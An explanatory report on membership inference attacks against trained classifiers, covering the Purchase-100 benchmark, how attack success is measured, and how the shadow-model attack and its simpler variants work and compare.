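# Membership inference attacks on trained classifiers: the Purchase dataset and the effect of distributed training

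## What does a membership inference attack decide, and how is its success counted?

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data of a machine-learning model. The attacker already has the record, such as a shopper's purchase history or a patient's chart, and has some access to the trained model. The attack gives one of two answers: member, if the record was in the training data, or non-member, if it was not. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) were the first to run such attacks against machine-learning models, in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. The method has since become a common check on how much a model reveals about the people whose data it was trained on.

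In this report, the target model (the model under attack) is a classifier, a program that sorts records into a fixed number of classes. In the Purchase-100 task, a standard test in this field, a record is a list of 600 yes-or-no entries, one per product, and the classifier predicts which of 100 shopping styles the customer has. It outputs a prediction vector of 100 probabilities, one per class, that add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label.

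A developer trains a classifier on records whose classes are already known, adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, in many small steps that lower its loss on those records. The usual loss for one record is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. The developer then measures accuracy on test data, which are records from the same population that were not used in training. The generalisation gap is the accuracy on the training data minus the accuracy on unseen data. When Shokri and colleagues used Google's prediction service to build a Purchase-100 classifier, it classified 99.9% of its training records correctly and 65.6% of unseen records. Attackers exploit such differences in accuracy, and similar differences in confidence.

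### The attack as a game

In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) describe membership inference as a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker.

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads they pick a record at random from the training set, and on tails they draw one from the population.
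3. The attacker receives the record, its true class and access to the model, and guesses how the coin fell.

An attacker who ignores the model is right half the time, because nothing else the attacker knows (the record, the size of the training set, the make-up of the population) depends on the coin flip that decides membership. Any success rate above one half must therefore come from the model.

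The coin can also be flipped before training, with a fixed record x put into the training set on heads and left out on tails. The attacker then gets x and the trained model and has to decide whether the model was trained with x. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) treats this decision as a statistical test between two hypotheses. The first version measures an attack's success over a whole training set at once, while this one lets a researcher train many models with and without one person's record and measure the risk to that person, which can be far from the average.

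### What the attacker has to work with

With black-box access, the attacker can send records to the model and read the outputs, as any customer of an online prediction service can. With white-box access, the attacker also has the parameters and can calculate how training on a given record would have changed them. Shokri and colleagues worked black-box, in part against models from Google and Amazon whose type and structure the companies did not disclose. The black-box attacks that Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) ran on diagnostic models in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* need only one query to the target model for each record tested. An attacker who can watch the parameters change during training has a further advantage. Outsiders rarely can, but a party that helps to train a shared model may well be able to.

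Most attacks also rely on knowledge of the population. An attacker who can get records like those in the training set can train shadow models, which imitate the target but have known training records, and compare their outputs for members and non-members. Shokri and colleagues also tested attackers who had only general statistics about each feature, or no data except what they could synthesise by querying the target.

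In the game, the attacker receives the complete record and its correct class, which is a generous assumption. Knolle and colleagues tested a weaker attacker on emergency-department records, one who knew only basic facts such as a patient's age, sex, chief complaints and vital signs. Success generally fell, though some patients remained highly exposed.

### Why one bit can do harm

An attacker who already has a person's record can still learn that the person belonged to a certain group. Shokri and colleagues give the example of a model built from the clinical records of people with one disease. Learning that a patient's record helped to train it can reveal that the patient has the disease. Knolle and colleagues point to an existing model that predicts from routine blood tests whether cancer immunotherapy will work, where membership in the training set reveals that a person has cancer. They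 add that membership may be harmless if a model was trained on the general population. The harm therefore depends on how the developer chose the training set, which attack scores don't measure.

Geneticists faced the same problem earlier. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* that pooled genetic data can reveal whether a particular person is in the pool. Studies of the genetic roots of disease used to publish such data, including how common each variant was among the patients, on the assumption that pooling hid the individuals. The test examines hundreds of thousands of places where people's DNA commonly differs. At each place, it compares the person's variant frequency (0, one half or 1) with the frequencies in the pool and in a reference population of similar ancestry. Each person in the pool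 shifts its frequencies very slightly towards their own. One such shift is too small to distinguish from noise, but the sum over all the places is not, and the test could detect people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2008) removed the pooled files of individual studies from public access on 25 August, four days before the paper's publication date. Its fact sheet explained that an intruder would first need a detailed genetic profile of the person from some other source, and would then learn only that the profile was in, for example, the disease group. Ten years later the agency reopened most of these results, but kept extra protection available for studies of isolated populations or stigmatising traits. Green (2018), in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, a post he co-wrote for the agency, reported no known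 case of anyone being matched to a study this way outside research meant to show that it was possible. That is a fair reason not to assume that every demonstrated attack leads to harm, although a successful intruder would have little reason to announce it.

### Counting right and wrong guesses

Attack accuracy is the share of correct guesses on a test set that is half members and half non-members, so random guessing scores 0.5. Precision is the share of the records the attacker labels as members that are in fact members. Recall, or the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of members that the attacker labels as members. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker labels as members. Yeom and colleagues use another measure, advantage, which is TPR minus FPR. On a half-and-half test set, it equals twice the attack accuracy minus 1.

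Shokri and colleagues attacked an undefended neural network trained on Purchase-100 and reported an accuracy of 0.92, a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 1.00. They did not report a false-positive rate (FPR), but it can be calculated from these figures. When members and non-members are equal in number, precision is TPR / (TPR + FPR), where TPR is the recall, so the FPR is 0.13 / 0.87, or about 0.15. The attack therefore mislabels roughly one non-member in seven as a member. (The accuracy should then be the average of 1.00 and 0.85, which is close to the reported figure.)

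On a balanced test set that looks tolerable. An attacker in the world, however, may have a list of candidates of whom only a few were in the training data. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, imagine an epidemic, with a model trained on the patients a hospital admitted and the rest of the city as non-members. If there are γ non-members for every member, precision becomes

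precision = TPR / (TPR + γ × FPR).

The attack itself is unchanged, and so are its TPR and FPR. With 10,000 candidates, the Purchase-100 attack would do this:

| Members among the candidates | Correct accusations | False accusations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5,000 | about 750 | 87% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | about 1,340 | 43% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | about 1,480 | 6% |

In the last row the attacker still catches every member, and is wrong about 15 times for each time they are right.

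Jayaraman and colleagues measured the effect on an enlarged version of the Purchase data, choosing for each attack the decision rule that gave the highest precision. When the mix changed from equal numbers of members and non-members to ten non-members per member, the shadow-model attack's precision fell from 73% to 33%. The precision of a simpler attack by Yeom and colleagues, which labels records with low loss as members, fell from 73% to 21%. One of Jayaraman and colleagues' own attacks fell only from 98% to 97.5%, but it achieves this precision by labeling very few records as members. On the balanced set, it identified only about one member in a thousand.

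Other re-examinations have been just as critical of published attacks. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) recalculated precision assuming that a tenth of the candidates are members, and precision stayed at 95% or above in only 16 of 61 combinations of attack and dataset. A test set made up mostly of members can also make an attack look better than it is. *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) describes evaluations with five members for every non-member, where precision looks high despite a high false-positive rate. Labelling every candidate a member would give a precision of 83% there.

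### Why researchers now look at low false-positive rates

An attack normally gives each record a score, and the attacker labels those above a threshold as members, so a higher threshold labels fewer records. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

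Carlini and colleagues object to both accuracy and AUC as measures of privacy because both are averages. They compare two attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random on everyone else, while attack B is right 50.05% of the time about any user. The two have the same accuracy, but A is a serious breach for a few people and B is useless. More than half of the AUC comes from the part of the curve where the attacker wrongly labels over 50% of non-members as members, which no practical attack would do.

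Average accuracy can hide an attack's weakness at identifying members. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 photographs, using standard methods to limit overfitting, and ran the low-loss attack on it. The attack was 60% accurate overall. Among the 1% of images with the highest loss, which it labelled non-members, it was right every time. Among the 1% with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable at identifying members, it was right 48% of the time. The attack has the same weakness on Purchase data. Jayaraman and colleagues found that about 960 of 10,000 non-members had a loss of exactly zero. Any loss threshold that labels some records as members must include these non-members, so the false-positive rate cannot fall below about 10%.

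Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend fixing a very low FPR, such as 0.1%, and reporting the TPR there. At that FPR, the low-loss attack on their image classifier has a TPR of 0%. TPR at low FPR has become the usual measure. The FPR has to be so small because non-members can far outnumber members. If one candidate in 100 is a member, an attack that catches every member can wrongly flag only about one non-member in 1,900 and still reach 95% precision. An attack that catches a tenth of the members can wrongly flag only about one in 19,000.

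Carlini and colleagues prefer TPR and FPR to precision because these do not depend on how common members are, which is often unknown. Readers who want to know the precision must therefore supply the base rate themselves. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of language models, calls for both: TPR at a low FPR, and precision at a stated proportion of members. The right measure also depends on which error is worse. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) reserves attack accuracy for cases where the two errors are about equally bad. For searches for copyrighted works in a training set, where checking too many candidates is better than missing one, it measures how many non-members an attack can rule out while missing very few members.

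A real attacker doesn't know which records were in the training set, so they can't choose the threshold on the target model itself, as a researcher can. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) tested LiRA, the attack by Carlini and colleagues, both ways. LiRA produced no false positives when the thresholds were fitted to the target. When the thresholds came from shadow models and members made up 10% of the candidates or fewer, precision was often far too low to support an accusation against a named person.

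Even TPR at low FPR is an average over records, and some researchers now think it hides too much. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models per medical dataset on random subsets of patients. For each record, they compared the confidence of the models that had trained on it with that of the models that had not, which gave every record its own AUC. Over all records together, the attacks looked little better than guessing, but for a small number of patients they were close to perfect. On a set of skin images, the share of patients (counting each image as one patient) with an AUC of 0.95 or more rose from none with a small network to about one in ten with a much larger one.

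The false-positive rate can differ widely between records. In *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers usually pool the scores of many records and apply one threshold to all of them, so a pooled rate of 1% is the mean of the rates for single records. In their experiments, pooling made the average attack look stronger than it was. Rescaling each record's scores based on how models that never trained on it behave brought the estimate close to the true average.

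## What is the Purchase dataset, and how is a benchmark made from it?

Many of the figures in the previous section come from models trained on the Purchase dataset, a table of shopping records that began as data for a marketing contest. In 2014 Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, ran the Acquire Valued Shoppers Challenge. Entrants had to predict which shoppers would buy an item again after first buying it with a discount. *Prediction of the Shoppers Loyalty with Aggregated Data Streams* (Nikulin, 2016) reports that the 952 participants received almost 350 million rows of anonymised transactions from over 300,000 shoppers, with at least a year of history before each discount offer. Each row records the shopper, store chain, department, date, quantity and amount paid, along with the item's category, company, brand and pack size.

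### From receipts to a table

Shokri and colleagues condensed these transactions into a table with one row per customer and one column for each of 600 items. An entry is 1 if the customer bought the item during the year and 0 if not. The table leaves out how often they bought it, when, where and for how much.

Jayaraman and colleagues report that Shokri's group picked the 600 items arbitrarily and kept only customers who had bought at least one of them. This removed more than a third of the roughly 311,500 shoppers and left 197,324. Jayaraman and colleagues needed more records for their own tests, so they repeated the procedure with the 600 items bought most often. Their dataset, Purchase-100X, has about 300,000 customers.

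It is less clear what a column stands for. Shokri and colleagues write that each one is a product, and they list product names among the fields of the raw data. Nikulin's list of the fields includes category, company and brand but no product name, and the contest organisers used those same three fields to specify which goods a discount covered. A column therefore probably stands for a combination of fields, such as everything one company sells in one category, rather than a single named product, but Shokri and colleagues do not specify which fields they combined. An attack works the same way in either case, but the difference affects how much a record reveals, because "bought this company's soft drinks" is less specific than "bought this bottle". *Towards Measuring Membership Privacy* (2017) avoids the ambiguity by using a separate table built from the same Kaggle data, with 836 columns that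 each stand for a product category, such as sparkling water.

### How clustering makes the labels

The table has no classes for a classifier to predict, so Shokri and colleagues grouped customers with similar purchases and used the group number as the label. The contest's own label, whether the shopper came back, would have been a poor choice for studying leaks. It has only two values, the organisers disclosed it for only about half of the shoppers, and it is hard to predict: Nikulin's entry finished 13th with an AUC of 0.61.

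The k-means algorithm is a common way to form such groups. It sorts records into k groups in four steps:

1. Pick k records as starting centres.
2. Assign every record to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the records assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no record changes group.

Take six invented customers and four items.

| Customer | Nappies | Baby food | Beer | Crisps |
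|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose k is 2 and the starting centres are A and F. The squared distance between two rows of ones and zeros is the number of entries that differ. B differs from A in one entry and from F in two, so B joins A. C also joins A, while D and E join F. The centre of the first group moves to (1, 0.67, 0, 0.33), because all three members bought nappies, two bought baby food, none bought beer and one bought crisps. The other centre moves to (0, 0.33, 1, 0.67). Every customer is still closest to the centre of their own group, so the algorithm stops. A, B and C become class 1, which a researcher might call "new parents", and D, E and F become class 2, which they might call "beer drinkers".

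The result depends on the starting centres. If they are A and B, the algorithm settles on one group of A, C and E and another of B, D and F, which separates people who bought no crisps from people who did. These groups are looser (the squared distances to the centres add up to 4, compared with 2.67 before), but the algorithm stays there because no single reassignment in step 2 improves them.

In the real table, each customer is a point with 600 coordinates, and k is the number of classes the researcher wants. Shokri and colleagues made five versions, with 2, 10, 20, 50 and 100 classes, and call each class a purchase style. Purchase-10 and Purchase-100 therefore contain the same customers and columns, and only the labels differ. Shokri and colleagues say they clustered the records but don't name the algorithm. The 10 classes in the 836-column table came from k-means.

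If the clusters do come from k-means, a customer's label is the number of the cluster centre nearest to their 600 entries. The classifier therefore has to approximate an exact rule from examples. With 100 classes and 10,000 training records, there are 100 examples per class on average, but Shokri and colleagues found that some classes had fewer than 30.

### Why researchers adopted it

Training a classifier on the Purchase data takes little compute. Shokri and colleagues used a neural network with about 90,000 parameters and one hidden layer of 128 units. Two of the image classifiers attacked in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) have 1.7 million and 25.6 million parameters. Compute matters because an attacker who uses shadow models has to train many classifiers to attack one. Shokri and colleagues trained 20 shadow models for the Purchase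 data.

A researcher can also change the number of classes without changing anything else, which is hard to do with photographs of real objects. In Shokri and colleagues' tests, the attack's precision rose from 0.505 with two classes to 0.935 with 100.

The table is also large for its kind. After Shokri and colleagues set aside 10,000 records to train the target model and 10,000 to test it, some 177,000 remained for shadow models. Each of the 20 shadow models needed 20,000 records, so their sets had to overlap, but none had to include the target's data. By comparison, their Texas hospital-stay data have 67,330 records, and their table of places that people visited in Bangkok has 5,010. The size of the Purchase dataset also helps researchers who want to spread the data over many nodes. *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* (Touat, Nicolas and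 colleagues, 2024) divided the Purchase training data among 150 nodes, giving each about 1,050 records. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, would give each node only 333.

Convenience is another reason researchers have used the dataset. Nasr and colleagues got the finished table from Shokri's group, and *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) uses a table from the same source. Neither team had to process the contest's transaction file, which is more than 22 gigabytes.

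### Why scores from different set-ups do not compare

Three influential set-ups all use the name Purchase-100 and have little else in common.

| | Training records | Network | Training | What the attacker has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shokri and colleagues | 10,000 | One hidden layer of 128 units, about 90,000 parameters | Up to 200 passes over the data | Outputs of the target, plus shadow models |
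| Nasr and colleagues | 20,000 | Hidden layers of 1,024, 512, 256 and 128 units, about 1.3 million parameters | 100 passes, keeping the version with the best test accuracy | Parameters and gradients, plus 10,000 known members |
| Touat and colleagues | 157,859 over 150 nodes | Four-layer network modelled on Nasr and colleagues', 1.3 million parameters | 250 rounds, with 10 local passes each | Every node's model, and a threshold tuned on the victim's own data |

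The classifiers also differ in accuracy. Shokri and colleagues' neural network classified 67% of unseen records correctly. Touat and colleagues trained models on connected nodes with two neighbours each, and the average model reached 77.4% at best, when every node had a similar mix of classes. Jayaraman and colleagues got 71% on their enlarged table, using a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units.

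Any of these differences can change an attack's score. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models*, which trains on 20,000 Purchase-100 records, reports that models become less vulnerable as the training set grows. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (2024) compares a small version of Purchase-100 with the full one. On the small version, the low-loss attack had an AUC of 0.589 against one network and 0.666 against another. On the full version, its AUC was 0.529, which is close to random guessing, and the classifier was more accurate.

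Attack accuracy can differ even between models trained on the same records. Shokri and colleagues used one set of 10,000 customer records to train models on Google's and Amazon's prediction services. Their attack had a median accuracy of 94% against the Google model and 74% against the Amazon model trained with default settings.

The attackers in the table also differ in what they know. Nasr and colleagues' attacker already knows half of the training set and learns from it how the model responds to members. Touat and colleagues set the threshold that best separates the victim's members from non-members, which requires knowing in advance which records are members. They call this unrealistic and use it as an upper bound on what an attacker could do with the model's outputs. Shokri and colleagues' attacker knows none of the members. If Touat and colleagues report a higher attack accuracy than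 Shokri and colleagues, the gap may come from the distributed training, or equally from the stronger attacker or the thousand or so records on each node. Only comparisons within one paper, where the researchers change one thing at a time, can separate these causes.

### Objections to the benchmark

The labels are the benchmark's weak point. Nobody needs a classifier for purchase styles, because the procedure that created the styles can already assign any new customer to one. The classes also rest on choices with no outside justification: 600 arbitrary items, a number of clusters picked for the experiment and, if the algorithm was k-means, a starting point that can change the groups. A network that leaks membership on this task has memorised customers to learn artificial boundaries, and it may memorise less when the classes are real.

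Purchase-100 also has no agreed standard of accuracy. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* notes that it is not a widely used benchmark, though researchers often use it to test membership inference. Thousands of people have tried to build the best possible classifier for CIFAR-10, so readers can easily tell when a target model is poor. For Purchase-100, they can compare only with the accuracies in other privacy papers, most of which come from small training sets. A badly trained target model can therefore go unnoticed, and such models tend to leak more membership information.

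According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Carlini and colleagues, who devised the LiRA attack, make the related argument that the dataset is too simple to represent realistic privacy risk. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* reports the objection as applying only to the smaller version. It responds that anyone who held the full table would train on all of it and tune the model for accuracy, so researchers should do the same. Large tables of this kind are common in practice, and it is worth knowing how much a model trained that way leaks. This is a good answer to the charge of irrelevance, but the low-loss attack finds very little on the full table.

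Defenders of Purchase can also argue that shopping histories are more personal than pictures of trucks. Jayaraman and colleagues chose Purchase-100X partly because it resembles datasets that may hold sensitive information. *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (2025) studies such records directly, comparing the purchases of 4,248 US customers across demographic, health and lifestyle groups. The argument is weaker for membership inference, because the attacker in these experiments learns only that a customer was in the contest data, and nothing about what the customer bought.

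There are few alternatives to Purchase. Of the other tables that Shokri and colleagues tested, the Texas hospital data are too small for some purposes. For example, Jayaraman and colleagues could not use them for tests with ten non-members per member. On Adult, a table of US census records with two income classes, Shokri and colleagues' attack had a precision of 0.503, so Adult cannot be used to tell a good attack from a bad one.

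Researchers have therefore kept using Purchase-100 but rely on it less. In the 2025 version of their paper, Touat and colleagues use it as the only tabular dataset of four; the other three contain images. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, from 2026, includes it "for completeness" alongside photographs and traffic signs. That study trains the Purchase-100 classifier once plainly and once with stronger measures against overfitting. These include dropout, which switches off a random half of the units at each training step.

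## How does the shadow-model attack work?

An attacker does not know which records the target classifier was trained on, so they cannot directly learn how its outputs differ for those records. Shokri and colleagues got around this with shadow models, which are similar to the target but trained on records the attacker knows. The attacker then trains an attack model to distinguish the shadow models' outputs for members (records used in training) from their outputs for non-members. The method assumes that similar models, trained in a similar way on similar records, also reveal their members in a similar way. If that holds, an attack model that works on the shadow models will work on the target.

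### The attack step by step

Against a Purchase-100 classifier with 10,000 training records, the attack runs as follows.

1. The attacker collects shopping records in the same format as the target's and from a similar population.
2. They draw 10,000 of these records at random to train a shadow model, and another 10,000 to hold out. They do this 20 times, which gives 20 shadow models.
3. They query each shadow model with its own 20,000 records. If the record helped to train that model, they label the prediction vector "in". Otherwise they label it "out".
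4. They sort the resulting 400,000 labelled vectors by the true class of the record, which gives about 4,000 per class, and train one attack model on each class's vectors.
5. They send the record they are curious about to the target and pass the prediction vector to the attack model for that record's class. The attack model returns a probability that the record is a member.

Only step 5 queries the target model, once per record. Shokri and colleagues kept the target's training records out of their shadow models' training data. This is the hardest case for the attacker, because any overlap would help.

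The shadow models also need to be trained similarly to the target. An attacker who knows the target's type and structure can copy them. Otherwise, the attacker can use the same commercial service that trained the target. To attack a classifier built with Google's prediction service, Shokri and colleagues uploaded their shadow data to that service and let it build the shadow models.

The attack model for Purchase-100 was a simple neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units, which took the 100 probabilities as input and output "in" or "out". Any binary classifier would work. Shokri and colleagues also successfully trained attack models on Google's service.

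The attacker trains a separate attack model for each class because the same output can mean different things in different classes. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that class 12 is easy and the target usually gives the correct class a probability of about 0.99 for members and 0.90 for non-members. Class 80 is hard, and the probabilities are about 0.90 for members and 0.40 for non-members. A probability of 0.90 then points to a non-member in class 12 but a member in class 80. An attack model that sees both classes without class labels cannot make this distinction.

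Classes also differ in size. A class that makes up 0.3% of customers contributes about 30 members and 30 non-members to each shadow model, so its attack model has about 1,200 training examples instead of 4,000.

### Three substitutes for real shadow data

In the main experiments, the shadow records came from the rest of the Purchase table, which is as close to the target's data as an attacker could get. Shokri and colleagues also tried three weaker sources.

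The first method needs only access to the target model. It assumes that a record the target classifies with high confidence probably resembles the target's training records. The attacker can search for such records by hill climbing, making random changes to a record and keeping those that raise the target's confidence. To synthesise a Purchase record of a chosen class, the attacker follows these steps.

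1. Fill in the 600 entries at random and query the target.
2. Flip 128 randomly chosen entries and query again. If the probability of the chosen class is at least as high as before, keep the new record. If it is lower, return to the old one.
3. After ten rejections in a row, halve the number of entries to flip, but never go below four.
4. When the chosen class is the most probable one and its probability exceeds 0.2, add the record to the shadow data with a chance equal to that probability. Otherwise continue from step 2.

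Shokri and colleagues made 30,000 synthetic records, using an average of 156 queries for each, or about 4.7 million in total. They trained eight shadow models on these records. The target's average confidence in them was 0.24, which is low for a trained classifier but well above the 0.01 that a uniform guess over 100 classes would give.

The attack model has to learn what separates confident predictions on training records from those on other records. Shokri and colleagues point out that it can't simply learn to recognise records that the target is confident about, because the "in" and "out" records both come from the same search.

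The second source is general statistics. An attacker may know what share of customers buys each item, perhaps from published market research, without having any individual's record. They can then invent customers by drawing each purchase independently at the item's known rate. Shokri and colleagues trained 20 shadow models on 187,300 customers invented this way. These customers buy each item as often as real ones do, but without the links between items, such as the tendency of people who buy nappies to buy baby food as well.

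The third source of shadow training data is real data with errors in it. Shokri and colleagues tested this on their table of places visited in Bangkok, not on Purchase, by altering 10% or 20% of the entries in the shadow records. Precision was 0.678 with clean records, 0.666 with 10% noise and 0.613 with 20%, and recall stayed at 0.98 or above. The attack tolerated a fair amount of error, although it was not very precise on this table even with clean records.

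### Results on Purchase-100

Shokri and colleagues attacked the same Google-trained Purchase-100 model using shadow models trained on real records, records generated from general statistics, and records generated by hill climbing. They reported precision and recall. The false-positive rate and attack accuracy in the table are calculated from those two figures for a test set with equal numbers of members and non-members.

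| Source of shadow data | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.935 | 0.994 | about 7% | about 0.96 |
| General statistics | 0.795 | 0.991 | about 26% | about 0.87 |
| Hill climbing | 0.896 | 0.526 | about 6% | about 0.73 |

With synthetic data generated from general statistics, the attack identifies nearly every member but wrongly labels about a quarter of the non-members as members. With synthetic data generated by hill climbing, it makes few such errors but misses almost half of the members. The paper's introduction gives the attack's accuracy with fully synthetic data as 90%, but that figure is the precision. The accuracy is much lower because of the missed members.

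The precision of the hill-climbing attack also varied widely between classes. For most classes it was close to that of the attack with real data, but for a few it was below 0.1, far worse than the roughly 0.5 expected from guessing. Each of these classes made up less than 0.6% of the target's training data, or fewer than 60 records. With so few examples, the target never learned to recognise the class confidently. Hill climbing searches for records that the target classifies with high confidence, so it had few to find for these classes, and their attack models had no good examples to learn from. An attacker would have some warning, because the search would often fail for a rare class.

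The introduction gives 94% and 74% as the median accuracy against the Google and Amazon models. These figures are also precisions, which Shokri and colleagues calculated separately for each of the 100 classes. The median precision was 84% for an Amazon model that made up to 100 passes over the data instead of 10. Recall was close to 1 for all three models.

Precision can differ from accuracy. In a class where the attack has a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 1, it wrongly classifies about 35% of non-members as members, and its accuracy is about 0.82. Mislabelling precision as accuracy therefore makes the attack on Amazon's model look slightly weaker than it was, and the attack with hill climbing look much stronger.

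Google withdrew its Prediction API in April 2018, so nobody can repeat the experiment on the original service. The Google model was also a poor classifier by later standards.

### How many models does the attacker need to train?

The attack uses 20 shadow models and 100 attack models to decide whether a record was in the training set. Shokri and colleagues expected more shadow models to make the attack more accurate but require more computation. *ML-Leaks* (Salem, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether fewer models would be enough.

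Salem and colleagues trained one shadow model and one attack model. The attack model received only the three highest probabilities in the prediction vector, in descending order and without their class labels. On Purchase-100, this attack had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.86 against a neural network they trained themselves, and 0.90 and 0.89 against a model from Google's service. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, its precision and recall were both 0.95, compared with 0.95 and 0.94 for the original method, which used ten shadow models and 100 attack models. Increasing the number of shadow models from one to ten on Purchase-100 and three other datasets made no significant difference.

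The two groups probably disagree because their attack models need different amounts of data. One shadow model of the original size would produce 20,000 labelled vectors, which would give each of the 100 attack models about 200 examples of 100 numbers each. A single attack model that uses three numbers per example can learn from all 20,000 examples, so it would gain little from more shadow models.

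The attack model doesn't have to be a neural network. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) uses one threshold per class instead. The attacker trains a shadow model and records the probability it gives to the correct class for members and non-members of its training set. For each class, they choose the threshold that best separates the two groups, then apply it to the target model's probabilities. Against a Purchase-100 network trained on 19,732 records, the thresholds were 67.1% accurate, compared with 67.6% for a neural attack model. On the Texas hospital data, the thresholds were 67.8% accurate, compared with 63.0% for the neural attack model.

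The same experiments included an even simpler attack, which labels a record as a member whenever the target classifies it correctly. This attack was 59.5% accurate on Purchase-100, so using the shadow model and the neural attack model together added about eight percentage points of accuracy.

The benefit of using a separate threshold for each class depends on the data. On the Texas data, separate thresholds raised accuracy by one to four points over a single threshold. On photographs, Carlini and colleagues found that separate thresholds improved neither accuracy nor the TPR at low FPR.

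Salem and colleagues left out the shadow model. Their simplest attack uses only the target's output and labels a record as a member if the highest probability exceeds a threshold. The attacker does not need to know the record's true class. Measured over all thresholds, the attack's AUC was above 0.8 on several datasets.

Choosing one threshold is hard because no fixed value worked on every dataset. Salem and colleagues suggest querying the target with 1,000 random records, treating these as non-members, and setting the threshold at the level that only the top 10% of them exceed. This worked well on most datasets but not on Purchase-10. A likely weakness is that random records are not realistic non-members. For the Purchase data, Salem and colleagues set each entry by a coin flip, so every invented customer buys about 300 of the 600 items.

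Real records from the population are a better guide for choosing the threshold, if the attacker has them. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi et al., 2021) sets the threshold from the target model's outputs on such records. This attack needed no shadow models, and it caught at least as many members as the shadow-model attack at any given false-positive rate.

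Ye and colleagues also explain why the shadow models had added so little. A threshold learned from shadow models is the one that works best on average across records and models. It therefore depends on signals that most members of most models share, mainly overfitting, which an attacker can measure directly on the target model.

### Does the attacker need to know what kind of model the target is?

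Salem and colleagues first changed the details of the shadow network while keeping it a neural network. On Purchase-100, halving the number of hidden units, the batch size and the strength of regularisation gave a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.83. Doubling them gave 0.82 and 0.80. Both results are close to the one from an exact copy.

Salem and colleagues found that the attack worked badly when the shadow model was a different type from the target, such as a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees) for a neural network target. They instead trained one shadow model of each likely type and pooled the outputs. With a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression (which predicts from a weighted sum of the entries), the pooled attack did about as well as one in which the attacker knew the target's type. The exception was a random forest target, for which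 precision fell from 1.00 to 0.94 and recall from 1.00 to 0.93.

Truex, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service*, are more optimistic about mismatched models. They tried every combination of four simple model types for the target, the shadow model and the attack model, on seven datasets. The types were decision trees, logistic regression, k-nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of the most similar training records) and naive Bayes (which treats each entry as a separate piece of evidence). They concluded that attack models transfer, so an attacker does not need to know the target's type.

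Their figures support a weaker conclusion. They report all 16 combinations of shadow and attack model against a decision tree trained on Purchase-20. Eleven were more than 80% accurate, but the lowest was 66%. On CIFAR-10, the choice of shadow model could decide whether the attack worked. Attacks on a logistic regression were 61% to 68% accurate with a logistic-regression shadow model, depending on the attack model, but 50% to 54% accurate with a decision-tree shadow model, which is little or no better than guessing.

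Truex and colleagues also point out that on five of the seven datasets, the most accurate combination used a shadow model of a different type from the target. However, using the target's own type for everything came within 0.16 percentage points of the best result on every dataset. An attacker who knows the target's type should therefore use it, and one who doesn't may still do well against a vulnerable target such as a decision tree.

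Later attacks require more of their shadow models. According to *GLiRA* (2024), which deals with image classifiers, the attack works well only if the shadow models' structure is at least as complex as the target's. An attacker often can't know the target's structure. *GLiRA* proposes distillation, in which the attacker trains each shadow model to reproduce the target's outputs on a set of records, instead of training it on the true labels alone.

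### Do the shadow data have to resemble the target's?

In their most surprising experiment, Salem and colleagues trained a shadow model on newsgroup posts, trained an attack model on its outputs, and used the attack model against a classifier of CIFAR-100 photographs. Precision was 0.94 and recall was 0.93, almost the same as when the shadow data were photographs.

An attack model trained on one dataset can work on another because it sees only the three highest probabilities. It learns nothing about text or images, and the two datasets can have different numbers of classes. When Salem and colleagues plotted these three probabilities for several datasets, members of the newsgroup and CIFAR-100 training sets fell into the same region, separate from the non-members. For other pairs, such as Purchase-10 and a set of handwritten digits, there was no such separation and the attack did not transfer.

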